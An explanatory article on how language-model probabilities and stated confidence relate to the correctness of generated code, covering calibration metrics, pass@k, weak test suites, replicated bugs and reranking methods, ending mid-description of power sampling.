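# Probability, confidence and correctness in code written by language models

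## What does a model's probability for a piece of code measure, and what counts as correct?

Programmers use large language models, which are neural networks that predict the next piece of text from the text so far, to write software. The model receives a prompt, such as a task description or an unfinished file, and continues it with code, called the completion. The probabilities the model computes while writing the completion also give the probability of the completion as a whole. A user can also ask the model for a second number, an estimate of how likely the code is to work.

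Both numbers would be very useful if they tracked whether the code works, because reading code closely takes time. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a team that accepts high-confidence code after a light review, reads medium-confidence code carefully and throws low-confidence code away. That policy only makes sense if high-confidence code is more likely to work, but the probability of a completion directly measures how likely the model is to produce that text.

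### How a model writes code

Models work in tokens, units of text that are often part of a word or a single symbol. At each step the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give an example with a four-word vocabulary, where scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the network then computes new probabilities for the next position.

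The probability of the whole completion is the product of these steps. If x is the prompt and y is a completion made of the tokens t₁ to tₘ, then

P(y | x) = p(t₁ | x) × p(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × p(tₘ | x, t₁, …, tₘ₋₁)

Each factor is conditional on the prompt and on all the code the model has already written. If line 2 contains a mistake, the probabilities for line 3 are conditional on that mistake, and later code that is consistent with it can have high probabilities.

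A sequence's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly with length. If every token has probability 0.99, a function of 100 tokens has a probability of about 0.37, and one of 300 tokens about 0.05. People therefore usually work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum and keeps the numbers within a range that a computer can store. Dividing that sum by the number of tokens gives the mean log-probability, which removes the penalty on length. *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same quantity in another form, the geometric mean of the token probabilities, while Spiess and colleagues also use the plain average.

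The method of combining token probabilities can greatly change the score. Suppose a completion has 200 tokens, 199 with probability 0.99 and one with probability 0.01. The sequence probability is about 0.001, the geometric mean is 0.97 and the plain average is 0.985. Both averages are high, even though one wrong token can break a program. Bouchard and colleagues also test the lowest single token probability as a score, reasoning that one improbable token may indicate an unreliable answer.

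In the first stage of training, as Jurafsky and Martin describe it, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights on a huge amount of existing text to lower the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. In a model trained only in this way, each factor estimates how often a token follows a given context in text like the training text. Spiess and colleagues found such models well calibrated at the level of single tokens. But the loss contains no term for whether the program runs.

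### Temperature and greedy decoding

A model's next token can be picked by sampling, which draws at random according to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.44 comes up 44% of the time. Temperature is a number that divides all the scores before the softmax. In Jurafsky and Martin's toy vocabulary of four words, a temperature of 0.5 raises the top word's probability from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. A temperature of 10 puts all four words between 0.23 and 0.27. Higher temperatures therefore make output less repetitive but more likely to contain oddities.

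Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which is the limit of sampling as the temperature goes to zero. It has no randomness, so the same model and prompt give the same code. Jurafsky and Martin consider its output too generic for ordinary text. For code, it is a fairly standard choice when the user will see only one answer. Spiess and colleagues used it, reasoning that busy developers tend to look at just the first suggestion.

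Greedy decoding only approximates a search for the most probable program, as Columbia University's *COMS 4705* lecture notes point out. Suppose the first token is either `for`, with probability 0.6, or `while`, with probability 0.4. The best continuation has probability 0.5 after `for` and 0.9 after `while`. Greedy decoding chooses `for` and ends with a sequence probability of 0.30, although the best `while` version has 0.36. The model's first answer can therefore differ from its most probable answer.

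Users of some of the strongest commercial models can no longer see any of this. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers have to remove the temperature setting and the request for log-probabilities whenever the model reasons before it answers, and they cannot switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* likewise tells developers to leave out temperature and related sampling settings. Developers cannot switch off thinking in those models either, although the model itself determines when and how much to think. Reasoning also changes what the probabilities would mean. The code comes after a long stretch of the model's own text, so its token probabilities are conditional on a plan the model has already written, and they can be close to 1 even if that plan is bad.

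### What counts as correct

The older way to grade generated code was to compare it with a reference solution, either exactly or by overlap of words and phrases. BLEU, a score borrowed from machine translation, measures overlap. But a task has an enormous number of correct programs, which may use different variable names, loops or algorithms, and most of them look little like the reference.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, argued for functional correctness instead, which means that the code behaves as specified. They checked this with unit tests, small programs that run the code on an input and check the output. For this they wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. The BLEU scores of right and wrong solutions that their model, Codex, produced for the same problem overlapped heavily.

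Spiess and colleagues measured how often the two standards give different results on real projects. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 fill in missing lines in popular open-source Python code. About 33% of its lines passed all the tests, and about 24% matched the original line exactly. Of the exact matches, 6.89% failed some test because the tests were flaky, meaning their results depended on things like the network or the order of execution. By these figures, roughly a third of the passing lines did not match the original.

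Since sampling gives a different program each time, one also has to say how many tries the model gets. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled completions passes the tests. Chen and colleagues estimate it by drawing n completions for a problem, with n at least as large as k, and counting the number c that pass:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n, so the fraction is the chance that all k chosen completions are wrong. The final figure is the average over all problems. If 3 out of 10 completions pass and k is 2, there are 45 possible pairs, and 21 of them contain only wrong completions, so pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53. The shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.3)² gives 0.51, which is too low because it treats the draws as if the same wrong completion could come up twice. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut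 is biased. They used 200 samples per problem.

Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. The best temperature also depended on the number of samples. For one of the smaller Codex models, it was 0.2 with one sample and 0.8 with 100, since more varied samples help when only one has to pass. But the 100-sample score, pass@100, assumes an oracle that can identify a passing sample, so a user with 100 candidate programs and no tests would still have to choose among them.

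### Passing tests is evidence

A function that takes two 32-bit integers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a test suite tries perhaps ten of them, so it can miss bugs. *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (2026) gives an example. The task was to maintain two lists, A and B, under a series of updates, queries and commands to copy one list onto the other. One candidate program copied the list with `A = B`, where it needed `A = B[:]`. In Python, `A = B` makes both names refer to the same list, so a later change to one also changes the other. The program passed all 16 tests that the researchers' method had generated and selected, but failed 4 of the 8 tests that came with the problem. To expose the bug, a test has to copy a list, then update one of the two, then query the other, and none of the 16 did this.

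Professional test suites have the same kind of gap. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. For each issue, a model has to write a fix, called a patch, without seeing the hidden tests used to check it. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes an issue from the web framework Django where the developers' tests check only what the function `escape()` returns. They never run `urlize()`, which processes web addresses at a later step, so a patch that fixes `escape()` but not `urlize()` passes every test.

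In *SWE-ABS* (2026), researchers generated stronger tests for the same benchmark, partly by writing plausible wrong patches and looking for tests that would catch them. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a later audit, reports that the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before, or about a fifth. That count depends on the new tests being correct. The SWE-ABS researchers had first found 53 tasks where their added tests required patches to share some peculiarity of the reference patch, and they revised or removed those before counting.

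Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve reliably in 64 runs. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a valid fix fails unless it happens to use the same name. The audit covered only problems where models kept failing, so the share of bad tests in the whole benchmark is presumably lower. In nearly every measurement of this subject, "correct" means "passed these tests", which can wrongly accept or reject code.

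### Likely text, good ranking, honest percentages

People use a confidence number to judge three different things and often confuse them. The first is whether the code is likely as text, which the sequence probability measures directly. The second is discrimination, or whether the number ranks correct code above incorrect code. The third is calibration, for example whether 80% of the completions with 80% confidence work. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) defines the ideal: at every level p, predictions with confidence p are correct with frequency p. Spiess and colleagues compare calibration to weather forecasting, where it should rain on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast.

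An invented example shows how the last two can differ. A model writes ten completions and gives each one a confidence, and four pass the tests. The right-hand column shows the same confidences, each lowered by 0.36.

| Completion | Passes the tests | Stated confidence | Lowered by 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| B | yes | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| C | no | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| D | yes | 0.85 | 0.49 |
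| E | no | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| F | yes | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| G | no | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| H | no | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| I | no | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| J | no | 0.45 | 0.09 |

The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct completion scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Four correct and six incorrect completions make 24 pairs. Of the correct ones, A and B each score above all six incorrect ones, D scores above five and F above four, which gives a good AUROC of 21/24, or 0.875. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so one can compute it from raw log-probabilities even though they are not percentages.

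Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the completions into bins of similar confidence and takes the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each bin. With bins 0.2 wide, A to E fall into the top bin. Their average confidence is 0.90 and three of the five pass, so the gap is 0.30. F, G and H average 0.70 and one of the three passes, a gap of 0.37. I and J average 0.50 and neither passes, a gap of 0.50. The weighted average is 0.36, which is bad. For comparison, *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) gives the example of a model that is always 100% confident but right only 20% of the time, which has an ECE of 0.8.

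The Brier score doesn't use bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower is better. Completion A adds (0.99 − 1)² = 0.0001 to the sum, and C adds 0.81. The average over all ten completions is 0.297.

That number means little until one compares it with something. The natural comparison is a forecaster who knows only the base rate, the share of all completions that are correct, and gives it as the confidence every time. With a base rate r this forecaster's Brier score is r(1 − r), here 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The skill score is the improvement over that reference:

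skill score = (reference Brier − actual Brier) / reference Brier

The skill score for the stated confidences is (0.24 − 0.297) / 0.24, or −0.24. The model ranks its completions well, but a user who took its percentages at face value would do worse than one who assigned 40% to every completion. The confidences in the lowered column keep the same order, so AUROC stays at 0.875, but ECE drops to 0.07, the Brier score drops to 0.168, and the skill score rises to +0.30. The correction of 0.36 came from knowing the outcomes, so a user who has never tested this model's code on similar tasks cannot work it out.

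If all ten completions instead have a confidence of 0.40, they fall into one bin whose average confidence and accuracy are both 0.40, so ECE is exactly zero. The Brier score equals the reference, so the skill score is also zero. Every pair is a tie, which counts as half a win, so AUROC is 0.5. The ECE is perfect, but the confidences are useless for deciding which completion to trust. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) calls this bucket collapse. When the base rate comes from other data, ECE will be near zero instead of exactly zero, but the problem is the same.

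*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) warns that ECE also depends on how the bins are drawn, especially when small samples leave them sparse. If all ten lowered confidences go into one wide bin, their ECE falls from 0.07 to zero even though the forecasts are the same. Raw Brier scores are hard to compare across benchmarks because the reference score changes with the base rate. GPT-3.5 solved about 72% of MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, and Spiess and colleagues put the reference there at 0.20. A Brier score of 0.20 is therefore no better than the reference on MBPP, but it would be a real improvement on a benchmark where half the completions pass and the reference is 0.25.

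A perfect forecast has a skill score of 1, and the scale has no lower limit. Skill scores look small even when forecasts are useful. Spiess and colleagues mention that the German weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for good forecast quality, and that the news site FiveThirtyEight reported about 0.13 for its predictions of World Cup matches.

A model's probability for a piece of code measures how likely the code is as a continuation of the prompt. In the copying bug above, `A = B` and `A = B[:]` differ by three characters. Both are ordinary Python, and the broken version may well be the more likely text. Renaming every variable in the correct program would greatly change its sequence probability without changing its behaviour. Spiess and colleagues give a real case in which GPT-3.5 completed a function for clearing scheduled jobs with a buggy line that had an average token probability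 of 91%. Users want a ranking that puts working code first, or a percentage they can rely on, and it is far from obvious why a probability of text should supply either.

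## Why is the most probable completion usually the most common pattern?

Next-token training gives a model the lowest loss when its probabilities equal the frequencies in its training text. A short calculation shows why.

### How the loss produces frequencies

Suppose that 100 places in the training text look the same to the network up to a certain point. In 70 of them the next token is X, and in 30 it is Y. Because the network cannot tell these places apart, it has to use one probability q for X, and 1 − q for Y, in all of them. Its loss, the average negative log-probability of the actual next token, is then

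L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero at q = 0.7. Any other value of q gives a higher loss. The losses below use natural logarithms, so they are in nats.

| Probability of X | Probability of Y | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.611 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.950 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.389 |

The table stays the same if X is a widespread bug and Y is the working version. A network that gave the working version a probability of 0.7 would have a loss of 0.950, and training would move it back towards the bug. Each X in the text raises the score of X in proportion to 1 − q, where q is the probability the network gives X, and each Y lowers it in proportion to q. These effects balance when 0.7 × (1 − q) equals 0.3 × q, so again at q = 0.7.

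Longer stretches of code work the same way. If 56 of the 70 places with X continue with Z, the best probability for Z after X is 0.8. The product, 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, is the share of all 100 places that continue with X and then Z. In a perfectly trained model, the most probable completion would therefore be the one that most often follows the prompt. Whole functions rarely repeat word for word, so in practice the most probable completion is usually made of common pieces.

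Older language models, such as n-gram models, got these frequencies by counting. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues, 2015) describes how an n-gram model looks only at the last few tokens and computes how often each possible next token followed them in the training text. A neural network uses a much longer context, and almost every long context is new, so it has to estimate frequencies from contexts that are only partly similar.

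Greedy decoding then writes X every time, although only 70% of the programmers did. If X is the bug, greedy decoding never produces the working version, while sampling at a temperature of 1 produces it 30% of the time. All of this applies to base models, which have had no later training, such as training that rewards passing tests.

### A rare pattern can be likely in the right context

Consider a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. Almost everyone wants the Gregorian calendar, where a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400:

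`return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)`

Suppose the description above the function specifies the Julian calendar, which has a leap year every four years without exception. The correct line is then `return year % 4 == 0`, and the familiar Gregorian line is a bug. Tests can easily miss this bug because the two rules differ in only three years out of every 400, such as 1700, 1800 and 1900. A test with one random year has less than a 1% chance of exposing it.

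The network's probabilities depend on how common each line is given the prompt, so a clear prompt can make a rare line likely. For example, training text might contain 10,000 functions named `is_leap_year`, of which 9,700 use the Gregorian rule and 300 the Julian one. The word "Julian" appears above 97 of the Gregorian functions, perhaps in a remark about converting dates, and above 240 of the Julian ones. If the prompt doesn't include that word, the Julian rule should get a probability of at most about 3%. If it does, only 337 functions match, and 240 of them are Julian, so the Julian rule should get 71%.

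But a programmer may describe the same rule in words that no training file contains, for example by saying that the calendar belongs to a computer game in which every fourth year has an extra day. No function in the training data then matches the description, although thousands of Gregorian ones still match the name `is_leap_year` and the argument `year`. The result depends on how strongly the one unusual sentence affects the network's estimate compared with the familiar text around it.

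### Known bugs in real projects

In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) tested models on code where programmers had written a plausible but wrong line. They used bugs from popular Java projects that programmers had later fixed by changing a single statement. Removing duplicates and fixes that came with other changes left 16,899 bugs. The researchers gave each model the code above the buggy statement and compared its continuation with both the bug and the fix.

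The largest model of OpenAI's Codex family wrote the known bug 4,452 times, almost twice as often as the known fix, which it wrote 2,267 times. It wrote something else 10,180 times. For the other models, the ratio of bugs to fixes ranged from 1.30 to 2.10, and in one family, CodeGen, it fell steadily as the models got larger.

These ratios are much worse than the error rate on ordinary code, because the set contains only places where a human had already made a mistake. Jesse and colleagues cite an estimate of one such bug per 1,600 lines. Copying from the current versions of these projects can't explain the result, because programmers had fixed every bug in the set by February 2019 and OpenAI collected Codex's training data in 2020 or later. Old copies of the files may still have been in that data.

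Codex's completions had about the same log-probability whether they matched the bug or the fix, so a high probability did not show which of the two Codex had written. Completions that matched neither had lower log-probabilities, and when the researchers read a sample of 401 of them, about 90% were wrong. A low probability was therefore a fairly good sign that the code was wrong.

The ratio of bugs to fixes changed with the context. The researchers had another model write a short comment describing the fixed code, and inserted it just above where the completion would go. The largest Codex model then wrote 5,329 bugs and 5,149 fixes, a ratio of 1.03. The model that wrote the comments had seen the correct line, so its comments may have revealed part of the answer. Comments based on the buggy line also lowered Codex's ratio, to about 1.56, but raised it in the two other model families.

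Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, ran a similar test on 546 lines from Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs. In one, a programmer had computed `iterator2` from `p1` instead of `p2`, and GPT-3.5 made the same mistake. The researchers classified each generated line as correct or buggy by whether its text was closer to the fixed version or to the old bug. On average, each of the seven models wrote 151 correct lines and 149 buggy ones, and the other 246 or so resembled neither version. The researchers did not run the code, so some of the "buggy" lines may work.

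They report that 44.44% of the buggy lines were identical to the historical bug, although their figures for the seven models average about 37%. The share varied widely, from 15% for the small model Gemma-7B to 83% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o had probably memorized some of these files. On newer bugs, from 2021 to 2023, only about 21% of its buggy lines were exact copies, but it still wrote slightly more buggy lines than correct ones. Memorization therefore seems to explain much of the exact copying, but not the roughly even split between buggy and correct lines. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before it answers, had a similar split on Defects4J, with 192 correct lines and 178 buggy ones.

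Bugs copied from human code are probably a small share of the bugs in generated code. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024) reports that bugs in generated code generally differ from human ones, except for misinterpreting the task and missing a corner case. The Gregorian line in a Julian function is an example of both.

### A mistake already in the file

The context also includes any unfinished code in the file, along with its mistakes. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) took correct solutions to HumanEval problems and changed one operator in each to its opposite, such as `+` to `-`. They kept only the changes that made the program fail its tests, then cut each program off somewhere after the changed operator and had models write the rest.

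CodeGen-2B, a small open model, passed the tests 54.9% of the time when it continued the original code and 3.1% of the time when it continued the altered code. It did better than that, at 9.3%, when given only the problem description and the function's first line, so the altered code was worse than no partial solution at all. With real mistakes from rejected programming contest entries, its pass rate fell from 37.8% to 4.3%.

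Part of the fall comes from the design of the test. The models could add code after the mistake but could not go back and correct it, and in some programs no reasonable ending makes up for the wrong operator. Dinh and colleagues note that a working ending often exists. It would usually be odd, though, because it has to compensate for the earlier error. In public code, the lines after a mistake mostly come from someone who hasn't noticed it, so the most common continuation doesn't compensate for it.

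Token probabilities also helped find the mistake. The researchers looked for the line whose tokens fell furthest below the most probable alternatives, had another model rewrite that line, and then completed the program. CodeGen-2B's pass rate on the altered HumanEval code rose from 3.1% to 24.9%. The real contest mistakes were harder to find this way, and the pass rate on them was 7.2%, compared with 8.6% when the unfinished code was just deleted.

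### When familiar symbols change their meaning

In Python, the line `len, print = print, len` swaps two built-in functions. After that, `print` measures length and `len` writes to the screen, so a function that should print the length of x has to call `len(print(x))`. In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) placed swaps of this kind before each of 1,000 functions from GitHub and compared the probability of the original function body, now wrong, with that of a body adjusted for the swap.

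Every model tested always gave the wrong function body the higher probability. In two families trained mainly on ordinary text, Meta's OPT and OpenAI's GPT-3, larger models favoured it more strongly, while in CodeGen size made little difference. A larger model is better at estimating the usual continuation, which makes the error worse if the swap hardly changes its estimate.

The researchers could not get probabilities from the chat models of the time, so they showed them both versions and asked which was correct. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose correctly less than 4% of the time, and two Claude models 10–18%. Guessing would have given 50%, so the models were biased towards the familiar version. But this is an extreme test, since hardly anyone swaps `len` and `print`. The models also date from 2023.

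The more recent *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can follow new rules when they predict what a program does. The researchers gave 11 leading models programs in a small C-like language, along with formal rules for what each symbol does. Under the ordinary rules, models predicted the final values of the variables with up to 90% accuracy. The researchers then changed the rules so that, for example, `+` subtracts and `<` means "greater than". In another version, they replaced the usual symbols with letters from a rare ancient script. Accuracy fell by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points with altered rules and more complex programs.

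Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) set an easier task in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*. Open coding models only had to decide whether a program would run or break a rule, such as by dividing by zero, and name any rule it broke. They did especially poorly with both the swapped and the unfamiliar symbols, and worse on longer programs. Both papers conclude that models rely more on what they learned in training than on the rules in the prompt. That explanation fits the swapped symbols better than the unfamiliar ones, which had no earlier meaning for the models to use. Models apparently also have trouble applying any new set of rules.

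Neither test involved writing programs. The results suggest that models from 2025 and 2026 are still biased toward familiar meanings, but the drop may be much larger or smaller when a model writes code for an unusual request.

### How far common code is a good guide

Most published code works, because programmers usually run their code before they share it and fix or delete much of what fails. Working patterns should therefore greatly outnumber broken ones. If requests resemble the invented leap-year files, a model that always writes the Gregorian line is right 97% of the time. It is wrong only for people who wanted the Julian calendar, and if they try again with greedy decoding, they get the same wrong line.

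Ray and colleagues also found direct evidence that unusual code is more often wrong. They used an n-gram model to score lines from ten Java projects, including lines that programmers had removed in 8,296 bug fixes. When a fix removed at most two lines from a file, those lines were on average 1.67 to 1.80 bits per token more surprising than other code. Each extra bit halves the probability, so a typical token in a buggy line had roughly a third of the usual probability. Including fixes that removed up to 30 lines shrank the gap to about 0.8 bits.

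In one typical bug, from the network library Netty, a programmer called `setSuccess` where the same file used `trySuccess` three times. The fix lowered the line's surprise from 5.96 bits to 1.34. Another bug arose when a programmer copied a line containing `maxChunkSize` and forgot to change the name to `maxHeaderSize`. The correct line was 5.75 bits more surprising than the wrong one, because the wrong one already existed elsewhere.

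Later work makes the copied line look less unusual. *An Empirical Study on the Relationship between Defects and Source Code's Unnaturalness* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined bugs in several languages, using datasets that exclude the unrelated edits programmers often make along with a fix. Buggy lines were again often less predictable than correct lines elsewhere in the code. But the fixed lines were on average as unpredictable as the buggy lines they replaced, except for bugs related to checks. A low probability may therefore indicate an unusual part of a program, where people make more mistakes, but not which version of a line is right. Codex assigned similar log-probabilities to known bugs and known fixes, which is consistent with this.

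Jiang and colleagues also found that fewer than 1% of the lines flagged by low predictability alone were buggy. This is partly because bugs are rare. Ray and colleagues' data contain about 88,000 buggy lines and 58 million unchanged ones, a ratio of 0.15%. At that rate, even if flagged lines were five times as likely as average to be buggy, fewer than 1% of them would contain bugs.

Predictability also varies for reasons unrelated to bugs. In *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful*, Kotti, Dritsa and colleagues (2025) measured the perplexity of 2,254 files from GitHub. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average negative log-probability per token, so it is higher for less predictable code. Across the models they compared, perplexity was high for Shell scripts and low for Java, so a single cutoff for "suspicious" code would flag far more Shell than Java.

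A model can't necessarily edit code safely just because the code is predictable to it. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026), Borg, Tornhill and colleagues had five open models from 2025 rewrite 5,000 Python programs to make them cleaner, then ran tests to see which programs broke. A score for structural problems, such as deeply nested logic, predicted the failures better than the perplexity of the original code. The score is a product of CodeScene, where Borg and Tornhill work.

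The code that most often follows similar text can be wrong for the task at hand. The task may have an unusual requirement, the file may already contain a mistake, or something the code depends on may have changed since people wrote the training text. For example, the data library pandas removed the method `DataFrame.append` in 2023. Code from earlier years still contains it, so a model trained on that code can give the call a high probability even though it now fails. Naming the installed version of pandas in the prompt can help, but only if the training text contains enough code for that version.

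## If a model writes many versions, is the most probable one the correct one?

A user who has 100 versions of a function but no tests can rank them by probability with almost no extra work, because the model has already computed a probability for each one. In 2021, Chen and colleagues tried this with Codex-S, a version of Codex they had trained further on correct standalone functions.

With one sample per problem, Codex-S solved 37.7% of HumanEval's 164 problems. With 100 samples per problem, choosing the one with the highest mean log-probability raised this to 44.5%. Using the tests to pick a correct sample whenever there was one raised it to 77.5%. Ranking by probability therefore achieved about a sixth of the gain from perfect selection.

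Choosing a correct sample is harder on some problems than others. Chen and colleagues show three problems on which a single Codex sample passes with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. On the first, almost any choice works. The third asks for a function that undoes a rotation of three-letter groups, and only about one sample in 200 passes. A set of 100 samples contains a correct program about 39% of the time. When it does, there is usually only one, and the ranking has to put it above 99 wrong ones.

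### Summed or mean log-probability

The gain depended on using the mean. With the largest Codex model, choosing by summed log-probability could do slightly worse than picking at random. The two scores can put the same pair of completions in opposite orders:

| Completion | Tokens | Probability of each token | Sequence probability | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 0.90 | 0.349 | 0.90 |
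| Long | 40 | 0.95 | 0.129 | 0.95 |

The short completion has the higher sum of log probabilities, and the long one has the higher mean. Additional code lowers the sum, even when the function needs that code. A check for an empty list that takes five tokens, each with probability 0.8, cuts the sequence probability to about a third. If the function needs that check to be correct, ranking by the sum will tend to favour the versions without it.

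Padding and repetition can improve a program's rank under the mean. Suppose the short completion continues with 30 tokens of boilerplate that each have a probability of 0.99. Its geometric mean rises from 0.90 to 0.97, which puts it above the long completion, although the program does the same thing as before. In practice, padding seems to do less damage than the sum's bias toward short code.

Jain, Deoras and colleagues (2023), in *Lightweight reranking for language model generations*, tested mean log-probability more widely, using five models on HumanEval, MBPP and a cleaned-up version of MBPP. Choosing the program with the highest mean out of 25 beat choosing at random in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but the median gain was only 2.1 percentage points. The strongest Codex model had both the largest gain, 10.4 points on HumanEval, and the only loss, on MBPP.

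### Other ways to rank code without running it

Jain and colleagues focused mainly on a different score, which measures how much a program has in common with the other samples. In their example, a function should remove from one string every character that occurs in another. One wrong version removes the characters but returns a list instead of a string, and another returns a string but doesn't remove the characters. The correct version shares one feature with each of these, while the wrong versions share neither feature with each other. The correct version therefore scores highest, even though no two programs are the same.

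Their simplest score for a program is the average number of distinct tokens it shares with each of the other programs, so it needs no probabilities. A combined score weights each token by its probability and also uses the program's mean log-probability. The table shows the percentage of problems solved for two of the five models.

| Model and benchmark | Random choice | Mean log-probability | Token overlap | Combined |
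|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex-002, HumanEval | 43.5 | 53.9 | 53.9 | 56.8 |
| Codex-002, MBPP | 53.6 | 51.2 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| Llama-30B, HumanEval | 20.7 | 22.8 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Llama-30B, MBPP | 26.2 | 27.3 | 27.6 | 29.4 |

Overlap alone did worse than a random choice in 2 of the 15 combinations. The combined score beat it in all 15, with a median gain of 5.2 points. Probability is apparently more useful as one part of a ranking score than as the only part.

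A third approach scores each candidate in reverse, by how probable the prompt is given the code. A method called Coder-Reviewer combines this score with the usual probability of the code given the prompt. In the invented leap-year files, the word "Julian" appeared above 80% of the Julian functions and 1% of the Gregorian ones, so a description containing that word is 80 times as likely for the right function as for the familiar wrong one. If the model gave the word too little weight while writing the code, the reverse score can make up for it. The method needs a second pass of the model over every candidate, which Jain and colleagues describe as doubling the computation. They found that their overlap scores, which take little computation, were competitive with Coder-Reviewer.

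*Explain-then-Translate* (Tang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) used a similar two-way score for translating code. A model explained a program in English before translating it into another programming language, and the score ranked 20 explanations by how well the code and the explanation predicted each other. For Python to Java, using the score to choose an explanation, rather than choosing at random, changed the pass rate by between −1.3 and +2.4 points, depending on the type of explanation. For Python to Racket, a less common language, it first appeared to raise the pass rate by 2.4 points. In a check with 20 generated programs per problem, the pass rate was 40.7%, about the same as the 41.1% for random explanations.

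Another option is to train a separate model to recognize working code. CodeRanker is a classifier trained on programs labelled "pass" or "fail". In *Top Pass*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2024) point out that a classifier can be accurate on average and still rank a wrong program first. They generated 200 programs per problem and labelled them by running the tests. Their training focused on the highest-scoring programs and penalized the ranker when a top correct program did not score clearly above a top wrong one.

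In one problem, the program must check whether a string consists of some shorter string written twice. A typical high-scoring wrong program instead checks whether the string contains such a repetition anywhere. The code is clean and would be right for a slightly different task, so finding the mistake requires comparing the program with the problem description.

On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, a random ChatGPT sample solved 2.9% of problems, CodeRanker's first choice solved 6.1% and Top Pass's solved 7.3%. For samples from the open model DeepSeek-Coder, the figures were 5.2%, 7.3% and 9.7%. Both rankers clearly beat a random choice, but the test set has only 165 problems, so Top Pass solved just two more problems than CodeRanker with ChatGPT samples (12 against 10) and four more with DeepSeek-Coder samples (16 against 12). Both rankers also learned from test results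 on thousands of earlier problems, information that is not included in the probabilities of the model that wrote the code.

### Power sampling

All of these methods wait until the samples exist and then choose. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) instead changed how often each complete program comes up. Their target, the power distribution, raises the probability of every possible completion to a power α and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

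π(y | x) = P(y | x)^α / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of P(y | x)^α over all possible completions. With α = 1 this is ordinary sampling. With α = 4, a program that was twice as probable as another comes up 16 times as often, and as α goes to infinity only the most probable program is left. Researchers call this sharpening.

Lowering the temperature to 1/α raises the probabilities of individual tokens to the power α, before the rest of the program is known. This differs from raising the probabilities of whole programs to that power. Suppose a program can begin with A or B. A has one continuation, which gives a program with a probability of 0.40. B has three continuations, which give programs with a probability of 0.20 each.

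With α = 2, the power distribution squares the four programs separately. A gets a weight of 0.40² = 0.16, and the B programs together get 3 × 0.20² = 0.12, so A is the likelier start. A temperature of 0.5 squares the totals for the first token instead. A again gets 0.16, but B gets 0.60² = 0.36. After rescaling, the four programs have these probabilities:

| Program | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 0.5 | Power 2 |
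|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Each of the three B programs | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

At the low temperature, the model was less likely to write the most probable program than under ordinary sampling. Karan and Du argue that this matters for reasoning, where one high-probability early token can leave only poor continuations.

Nobody can compute Z for real programs, because the sum runs over every possible text. Karan and Du get around this with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard method from statistics that only needs to compare two candidates at a time. It works as follows:

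1. The model writes the next block of text, 192 tokens in their experiments, at a temperature of 1/α.
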